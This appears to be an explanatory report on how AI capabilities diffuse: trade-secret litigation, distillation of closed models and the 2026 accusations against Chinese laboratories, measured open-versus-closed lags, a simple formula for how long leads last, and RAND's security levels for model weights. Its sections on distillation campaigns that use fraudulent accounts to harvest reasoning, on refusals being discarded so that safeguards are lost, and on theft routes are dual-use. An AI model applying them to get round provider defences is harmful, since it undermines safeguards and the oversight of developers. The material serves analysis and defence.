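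Even a short non-compete could matter because the most valuable knowledge goes out of date quickly. If competitors will discover a training method within six months anyway, a researcher who spends those six months outside the industry loses most of what they could give a new employer. A confidentiality agreement is weaker because it forbids disclosure but still lets the researcher attend a rival's meetings, where even their reaction to a bad plan can reveal something. But non-competes also make it harder for a company to hire researchers who want to be free to move on.

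### What a trade-secret suit can stop

An employer in California can still sue over trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others don't have it and that the owner has made reasonable efforts to protect. American federal law lets a court order people to stop using stolen information and pay damages. But people may lawfully discover the same thing independently or work it out from a product they bought legally. Under the federal statute, a judge can restrict someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows.

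Elon Musk's company xAI tested these limits in 2025, when it sued OpenAI after some xAI staff had left. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate xAI's secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported that xAI's revised complaint still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former employees, and the judge didn't allow a second revision.

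The ruling shows how much an employer must be able to allege about its competitor, but it doesn't establish that xAI lost no secrets. Making those allegations is difficult when the evidence is inside the other company, and harder still if the secret is an idea that leaves no copied file. A lawsuit can discourage a departing engineer from taking the code repository, but it does little to protect an idea that can be explained in a few sentences and may be worth more than the code.

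Apple and OpenAI have been in a dispute over documents, which give a plaintiff more evidence to use, though the dispute concerns consumer hardware, not AI models. Apple sued in July 2026, accusing OpenAI and two former Apple employees of taking trade secrets, which they deny. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple* describes OpenAI's accusation that a man who had worked there for six months, between two periods at Apple, moved the files to a personal account and later briefed senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for this.

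OpenAI filed counterclaims against Apple on 27 November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. OpenAI said that 400 people had left Apple to join it and that Apple was trying to intimidate others who might follow. Even if Apple sees its suit simply as a defence of its property, such litigation can slow diffusion without a verdict, because an engineer may turn down a job that could mean years in court.

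### Training on another model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer can use it to copy abilities without recruiting the teacher's developers or having a description of their method. Developers first used distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and still do. A developer who owns the teacher can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token. An outsider usually gets only the text, which contains less information but is still enough for a student to learn from.

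The outsider starts with a model that can already write and gathers questions in the subjects it wants to improve. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, and throws out those that are wrong or badly written. Then it trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time by reducing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the question and $y_t$ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. A token to which the student gave a low probability adds a lot to the loss, so training changes the student most where it would have written something else. Developers use the same formula to train language models on ordinary text, and any competent team has the software for it.

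Chains of thought are especially useful for training a student model. An answer of 12 gives the student only one number to imitate, but a full solution shows every step. The mathematical examples that DeepSeek used for R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens each. A company might therefore hide its model's reasoning even if it has nothing embarrassing to conceal, and competitors would make an effort to get it.

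One stage in making R1 worked much like a controlled test of distillation. DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve several thousand problems, kept the correct and readable solutions, and had another model and some human annotators tidy them. The team then trained V3-Base on these examples to produce an intermediate model called Dev1. R1-Zero, the teacher, had also started from V3-Base's weights, but it had learned by trial and error, while Dev1 learned from examples.

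| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME | GPQA | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1-Dev1 | A few thousand tidied examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1-Dev2 | The same, then reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| R1-Dev3 | About 800,000 examples, not all of them reasoning | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| R1 | The same, then more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

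V3-Base had scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training, so a few thousand examples produced more than two-thirds of the improvement that R1-Zero had taken millions of attempts to make. The student followed instructions much better than its teacher, presumably because the examples had been tidied, but it was worse at mathematics and science. Guo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small number of examples, and later models closed the gap in mathematics. This case was unusually favourable, because a rival who distils a closed model starts from different weights and may get only summaries of the reasoning.

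DeepSeek also trained six smaller models, built by other companies, on R1's output. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% when trained on R1's solutions instead. A weak model rarely produces good solutions for reinforcement learning to build on, so its developer gained more from R1's solutions than from the method used to train R1.

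The amount of text needed is surprisingly small. DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, or around 0.03% of the text it had used to train V3-Base. But those examples work only because the base model already has broad knowledge of language, mathematics and code, so the follower must still build or download such a model.

Distillation also can't teach what the collected answers don't contain, so the student learns little about how the teacher would handle subjects nobody asked it about. If the answers state facts that the student has no other basis for, it may just learn to sound certain. A developer who wants to surpass the teacher has to add something else, such as the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used after each round of examples. The answers also reveal nothing directly about how the teacher's developer organised its training run or how it will build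 its next model.

Safeguards transfer poorly because a developer who collects answers to improve its model's abilities will probably discard refusals, which look like failures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models made by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the protections that American companies build in. That is plausible, but a developer could add its own protections, and a distilled model's safety depends heavily on whether the developer does.

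### The accusations of 2026

In its first large public accusation, on 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It acknowledged that distillation is legitimate in itself, but objected to competitors using it to acquire abilities much faster and more cheaply.

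Anthropic's next big report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out on 10 September and accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, and gives Anthropic's figures for the largest campaigns.

| Accused developer | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
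|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators collected Claude's reasoning and used it to train three versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. At the peak they sent nearly three million requests a day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and trained on its replies. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information. If the claim is true, people who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending their data to an American company.

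On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign, running since July, to extract hidden reasoning from its models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. In October, the technology news site The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to train their latest models. None of the three companies had confirmed this when IBTimes UK published its article.

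The American government has sided with the companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that on 8 September the National Security Agency and other agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese firms of extracting abilities from American models. Later that month, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

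Moonshot has denied developing its models by distillation. When Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, called the allegation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind a technology leader. He also said that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge of fraudulent accounts. Tian also isn't neutral, since Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, and his remarks appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper.

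Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and both gain if people believe that Chinese models are cheap because they are copies. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the latest claims. Similar answers aren't proof, because two models may write alike after learning from the same websites. No court has ruled on the complaints, which rest mainly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of service.

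Even if all the numbers are correct, Anthropic's records can show only what left its servers, not how much of it ended up in Qwen or how much Qwen improved as a result. An exchange is one request and one reply, and a single programming session can contain hundreds. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to develop training software and study model design, which are ordinary, though forbidden, uses of a programming assistant. DeepSeek needed fewer than a million examples for R1, so 151 million exchanges would be far more than enough to matter, though they could also include a great deal of repetition and waste.

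EconoTimes also objects that the disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation. R1 is some evidence that the dependence is limited, since its published training method works without a foreign teacher model. But R1 dates from January 2025, and a company with a working method can still save time by distilling. The accused laboratories probably combine distillation with their own methods, in proportions that outsiders can't estimate.

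### Making models harder to copy

A company that sells access to a model can't stop distillation completely, because every useful answer is also a possible training example. Providers can make collecting those examples slower and more expensive by hiding or summarising the model's reasoning, checking who their customers are, limiting how much new or suspicious accounts can do, and looking for usage that resembles harvesting.

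In October Anthropic said such measures had cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning on its platform by a factor of 10 to 100. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases within two hours. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* also lists the drawbacks the company admitted. Some software developers had to change their products, the filters block some legitimate requests (fewer than 0.1%, by Anthropic's count), and the company turned away significant revenue from the distillers.

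These results come from Anthropic's own monitoring, so they leave out any activity it didn't detect. The company said it expected a permanent contest with distillers and hadn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences. It also asked other providers to act, since distillers spread their requests among several of them. The sources behind October's report about GPT-6 Astra said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. If that is what happened, the restrictions protected Claude but didn't stop the laboratories from distilling another company's closed model.

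## How long a lead lasts

Rivals can copy a product, hire the people who built it, or find the same method themselves. A lead lasts until a rival succeeds in one of these ways, so its length is a rough measure of how well secrecy works. Most measurements concern open-weight models, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public.

Analysts measure a lag by taking a new model, finding the earliest rival that scored as high, and counting the time between them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of hard tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored as high 3.4 months earlier, but by June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long the ability Zhipu matched had already existed, and doesn't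 measure how long Zhipu would need to reach 60.

### Open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since the start of the year.

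For every day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The scores are uncertain, so they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated both scores each time. An open model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

This rule is lenient, since a model that is probably behind can still count as level. When the researchers required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which suggests a lag of about seven months, since Epoch AI has found that the frontier advances by about 14 points a year. The same test results therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on how it is measured.

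Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because it is smaller than the differences between the rules.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted from the day each model's weights became public. He used another Artificial Analysis index, whose scale stays the same over the years.

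| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until its next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Epoch's figure is longer partly because it averages over all the days between releases.

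The measured lag can change even more depending on which closed model is the starting point. Llama 3.1 came out only 71 days after the first closed model to reach its score. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test of programming on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, found that open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, and first did so with Llama 3.1. Both results can be true because Llama 3.1 surpassed GPT-4 and scored close to the newest closed models.

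R1 looks a little worse on these measures than in DeepSeek's own comparison with o1. Its 130-day lag on Raschka's index goes back to 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, so that weaker preview of o1 already scored at least as high as R1. The WeirdML analysis also found that R1 didn't fully catch up, although it was the first really capable open reasoning model.

Governments have also made estimates. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using outside data. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

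Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used data from METR, a research organisation that rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured in human working time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla also calculated that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That would be surprising after years in which open-model developers have followed the leaders, which suggests that the doubling times are less certain than they look. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

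### Hacking ability

The lag in one subject can be longer or shorter than the lag in general scores. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the lag in hacking ability by comparing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models. AISI measured this lag because defenders can use the time to prepare before a model with no enforceable safeguards can do what only closed models can do today.

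The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The models did worse on longer attacks. In one exercise, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model for hacking even when it was new. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks, although AISI gives these exercises less weight because it has only a few of them.

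In 2025 the institute measured gaps of six to ten months, so the lag seems to have shortened. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought unusually large advances. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open developers will repeat these advances as quickly.

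Later tests suggest that the advances left a gap. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Barry's index uses different tests from AISI's, so the two figures don't form a trend.

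### Changes at the top

The leading closed developers are much closer to one another. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, o1 led the longest, for just over three months.

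These figures exaggerate how often a company loses its lead because they describe models, and a company's new model can overtake its old one, as OpenAI's o3-pro overtook o3. Some changes are also too small to mean much. In early 2026 GPT-5.3 Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 all scored between 155.9 and 156.6 on the index, while the uncertainty for each extended from about three points below its score to eight above.

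The lead can change often even if ideas don't spread. If four companies improve at the same pace, tell one another nothing, and each release a model every 28 weeks, with the releases evenly spaced, the lead changes every seven weeks. The seven-week median is therefore poor evidence that secrets leak, although it does show how soon a leader is usually overtaken. Since GPT-4, no model on sale has led for as long as four months, so a company that took the six-month safety pause Bostrom imagined would very probably have fallen behind.

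Lags between countries have been longer. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models were behind by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In December 2026, Raschka found the reverse order among open-weight models, with the best American model about three months behind the best Chinese one.

### Why the measured lags may be too short

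Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests without making it equally good at other tasks. All developers have a reason to do this, but open models tend to do worse on private tests, so Epoch AI thinks open developers do it more. *How far behind are open models* compares separate collections of public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from poor hosting. People who run private tests often rent an open model from an outside company that promises not to keep their questions, and some of these companies run models badly.

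New tests are harder to prepare for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind when asked to reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. That is longer than the four-month lag on the general index, but this is a narrow test of visual reasoning, and open developers may have put less work into images.

Test scores also don't measure whether people can rely on a model for work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that customers pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely too strong for a model with millions of downloads. Still, if they are roughly right, the lag in useful work was far longer than 130 days in early 2025 and has since shortened considerably.

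Unreleased models distort all these measures. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a rival matches it in October, the measured lag is three months but the real one is nine. If the rival holds its model back longer, as DeepMind did with Gopher, the measured lag is too long. Today the leading closed companies probably hold models back longer than open developers do, because some of their models are too risky to sell or too useful to share, though outsiders can't measure the difference.

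Distillation shortens the lag in subjects where a follower collects the leader's answers, and leaves it longer elsewhere. That may explain part of Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, as The Decoder suggests, since American companies try to stop their models from answering questions about hacking. A follower that relies on distillation also needs the leader to keep selling access. A rival that stays four months behind released models could be much further behind a model that its developer uses only internally.

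Some errors favour the open models, but AISI probably underestimated GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

### A simple model of a lead

A short calculation shows how much of a lead comes from computing power and how much from secrets. Suppose the leader has just trained a model with k times as much compute as its follower can currently afford, using secret methods that get s times as much out of each operation as public ones. To match the model, the follower needs k × s times as much compute as it can now afford, or an equivalent combination of more compute and better methods.

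The follower improves in two ways. Its compute grows by a factor of c each year, and public methods become g times more efficient each year. After t years it is $(g\,c)^t$ times more powerful than at the start, so it catches up when

$$(g\,c)^t=k\,s,\qquad\text{or}\qquad t=\frac{\ln(k\,s)}{\ln(g\,c)}$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. The leader's later progress doesn't enter the formula, because the follower is chasing one finished model.

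Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute and no secrets (k = 10, s = 1), while the follower's compute grows fivefold a year and public methods become three times as efficient each year (c = 5, g = 3). The follower then lags by ln 10 divided by ln 15 years, or 10.2 months. A secret that triples the leader's efficiency (s = 3) adds ln 3 divided by ln 15 years, or 4.9 months. A more ordinary secret that saves a sixth of the compute (s = 1.2) adds about 25 days.

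A leader gains more from a secret when something else, such as a shortage of chips, is already holding its rivals back. If a follower can't get more chips (c = 1), the threefold secret adds a year to the lead, and tenfold compute alone gives the leader 25 months.

The secret also has to last longer than the follower would need to catch up if it already knew it. In the first example, the follower needs 10.2 months to reach the leader's compute and public efficiency even if it learns the secret on the first day. On this model, keeping the secret for six months adds nothing to the lead, and keeping it for twelve adds less than two months. A company far ahead in compute can therefore stay ahead for a time after an idea leaks, while a company with no such advantage depends on the secret from the start.

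### Why four months is surprisingly short

With the same growth rates, a four-month lag implies that k times s is only about 2.5. Secrets would then explain almost none of the lag, since the leaders' advantage in compute alone seems to be larger than 2.5.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 came out. K2.5 scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the uncertainty. Epoch's data put K2.5's training at about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and GPT-5's at about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or eleven times as many. If better public methods had made up the whole difference in training computation, they would have been improving about 170-fold a year. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, but even if it is three times too high, the methods would have had to improve 17-fold a year.

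Part of the explanation is probably that the real lag is longer. A six-month lag, Epoch's stricter figure, implies that k times s is 3.9. If public tests also understate the gap by a factor of two, the lag is twelve months and the product is 15, which would fit a tenfold advantage in compute and a modest secret. But this estimate relies on two corrections, and nobody has shown that the factor of two applies to Epoch's index.

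Distillation explains some of the rest, because the formula doesn't account for a follower that learns from the leader's own model. The follower may also have good ideas of its own. If these make it more efficient than the leader, then s, the leader's efficiency relative to the follower's, falls below one. Moonshot and DeepSeek have had to work with fewer chips and have put a lot of effort into using them well.

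Training compute also predicts a model's ability less well than it did for GPT-3. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning training cost little compared with training the base model, but it greatly improved the model's scores. When a cheap last stage of training produces a large gain, a follower doesn't need to match the leader's whole budget to get it.

The short lag therefore makes it less likely that the leaders have a secret that gives them a large, lasting advantage, though it doesn't prove that they have no valuable secrets. A secret that made its owner ten times as efficient should have added ten months to the lag, which would be hard to miss even with measures this rough.

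### How fast public methods improve

The value of a secret depends on g, and estimates of g differ widely. The eight-month halving time that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results on standard tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, hence the round figure of three. Their interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

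Epoch's data allow a rough check. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, 21 months after GPT-4's release, and V3 scored 133 on the index, compared with GPT-4's 126. If methods alone made up the difference in compute, they improved at least 2.8-fold a year. The true figure would be higher because V3 outscored GPT-4.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the Epoch index, also estimates g. It finds faster progress than Ho and colleagues did, but describes the two results as broadly consistent. The index covers text prediction and also abilities that come from later stages of training, so a higher figure is to be expected.

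Aaron Scher of MIRI got a much higher estimate in December 2025. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that the least compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. He called the analysis quick and warned that it might contain major mistakes. He also noted that the estimate describes catching up with an ability somebody has already shown, which is easier than reaching a new one.

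The table applies the formula to these rates, for a follower whose compute grows fivefold a year.

| Yearly improvement in public methods (g) | Lag from tenfold compute | Added by a threefold secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 12.5 months | 6.0 months |
| 3-fold | 10.2 months | 4.9 months |
| 5.3-fold | 8.4 months | 4.0 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 months | 3.0 months |
| 60-fold | 4.8 months | 2.3 months |

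Scher's highest rate gives a lag close to the four months that Epoch measured. This agreement is only limited support for either result, because both come from similar models and tests. If followers distil the leaders' models or tune their own to the tests, these shortcuts both shrink the measured lag and raise the estimate of g. The inflated rate is still the right one for estimating the value of a secret if the follower can keep taking the shortcuts. If the leader stops distillation, the lower rates become more relevant.

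The time a secret adds to a lead does not depend much on g, the rate of progress. Raising g from 3-fold to 60-fold only halves the time added by a secret that gives a threefold improvement. The size of the secret matters more, and the average rate is a misleading guide to it because a few ideas seem to have produced most of the progress.

Earlier work estimated that AI algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known innovations one at a time from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the gain unexplained.

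They then trained models of different sizes and found that the missing gain depended largely on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design for processing text, grows as developers use more compute. Extrapolating this trend let them account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from switching to the transformer. Most of the other innovations they tested helped about as much at small scale as at large.

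This fits Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas matter enormously, though the most important one here takes a great deal of hardware to be very useful. A small group that steals such a secret therefore gains little from it compared with a company that has a huge cluster. Because the gain depends on scale, s isn't a fixed number. A company might test a new design on a small model, see a gain of a few per cent, and publish it without realising how useful it will be at a thousand times the compute.

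The laboratories can also lower g by publishing less, because their own papers contribute to it. If public methods stopped improving and the follower discovered nothing itself (g = 1), a leader with ten times the compute would be 17 months ahead. A secret method worth another threefold increase in compute would extend that to 25 months, about the two-year lead that Yudkowsky considered adequate. Real followers do their own research, and some of them publish it, so a single company that stops publishing can't expect a lead nearly this long.

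### Cheaper training and the richest developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, which can erode a lead. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, gets more performance for the same money.

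Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, and three developers have enough compute for 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ operations. The largest developer has the ability now. If their compute stays fixed and methods become three times as efficient each year, the middle developer gets the ability after 2.1 years and the smallest after 4.2. But by the time the middle developer gets it, the largest can do what would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods. Two developers then have the original ability, but the largest still has ten times the effective compute of the middle one and will probably be the first to reach the next new ability.

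Publishing an insight also removes the discovering company's advantage s but doesn't change k. A company can therefore publish its methods and stay ahead if it has the most chips, but not if its lead rests mainly on s.

Whether such a lasting advantage is useful depends on the purpose. A company competing for customers needs to be better than its rivals today, but an attacker who wants to break into computers needs only a model that can do it, even if the newest one is much better. The performance effect could still help defenders if they get access to the stronger model first and use it to repair their systems in time.

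The argument concerns developers who train their own models. Open weights widen access much faster than falling training costs do, because users of an open-weight model pay only to run it. At the prices AISI found, one attempt at its long network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made much less progress.

Running the best open models still takes powerful hardware. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses 64 or more specialised chips. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points lower on the Artificial Analysis index than the best model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower. The measured lag of about four months therefore applies to people who rent an open model from a hosting company or own a cluster. The lag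 has been longer for someone with one good graphics card at home, but in August 2025 Epoch AI put even that at a year or less.

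## What security can protect

The size that makes a large model expensive to run also makes it slow to steal. Suppose a developer stores a model of 1.05 trillion parameters at one byte each, so that the weights fill 1.05 terabytes. Copying N bytes over a connection that carries r bytes a second takes

$$t=\frac{N}{r}$$

seconds. At one megabyte a second, the copy takes 1.05 million seconds, or about 12 days. At 100 megabytes a second it takes just under three hours. A company that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights therefore has much longer to notice a theft.

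A decisive insight may fit in a paragraph of a thousand characters, which the slow connection can send in a thousandth of a second. A thief may not need a connection, because a researcher who has understood the idea can remember it.

Even for weights, a limit on outgoing data helps only if the company's normal traffic is small compared with the size of the model. English text takes roughly four bytes per token. A service that writes a billion tokens a day sends out about four gigabytes, and would need almost nine months to match the model's size. A provider that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out nearly four times the model's size daily, so it has to set separate limits for each group of machines. Experts interviewed for RAND's 2024 report on securing weights argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and almost harmless to customers, while others thought it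 would achieve little and harm customers badly.

These limits also do very little against distillation, which needs no access to the weights. The examples DeepSeek used to train R1 would fill about 17 gigabytes, less than 2% of the size of the model above.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report is the usual reference for judging how well a developer protects its model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these against real computer systems. RAND estimated which attackers could use each method, and grouped the defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each aimed at a stronger class of attacker than the last.

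| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary commercial security products, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
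| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a network with no outside connection (except to serve customers), eight independent layers |

Insiders don't fit neatly in this table. A disloyal employee has far less money than a criminal syndicate but starts with access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same.

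A developer can't make up for a weakness in one area of security by spending more on another. Excellent network security won't protect the weights if somebody has left a copy on a poorly protected machine, or if an employee accepts a bribe. A company therefore has to meet all the requirements of a security level to get the protection it describes.

The budgets also explain why the team took theft by states seriously. The report cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. A state that values stolen weights at their training cost would find a $10 million operation worthwhile even with a one-in-seven chance of success. RAND thought the most capable states could run more than a hundred operations of that size a year, though they have many other targets.

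RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. It didn't think off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A company can cut its stored weights off from every network, but to sell access to the model, it must run at least one copy that customers can reach. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would let customers use a model without exposing its weights. It expected some of the necessary work to take years and to need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write requirements for data centres at this level.

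The experts agreed about the lower security levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. Almost all supported confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip is working on it, although in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for use with large models.

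### Protecting ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a matching scale for algorithmic insights in July 2026. To protect these insights, a company must first protect its weights, because a thief can work out some of the insights from them. The team kept RAND's 38 methods of theft and added six, most of which depend on what people say or on what others can see or overhear. Experts thought that amateurs could use several of the 44, because these rely on the defender's mistakes and require little skill.

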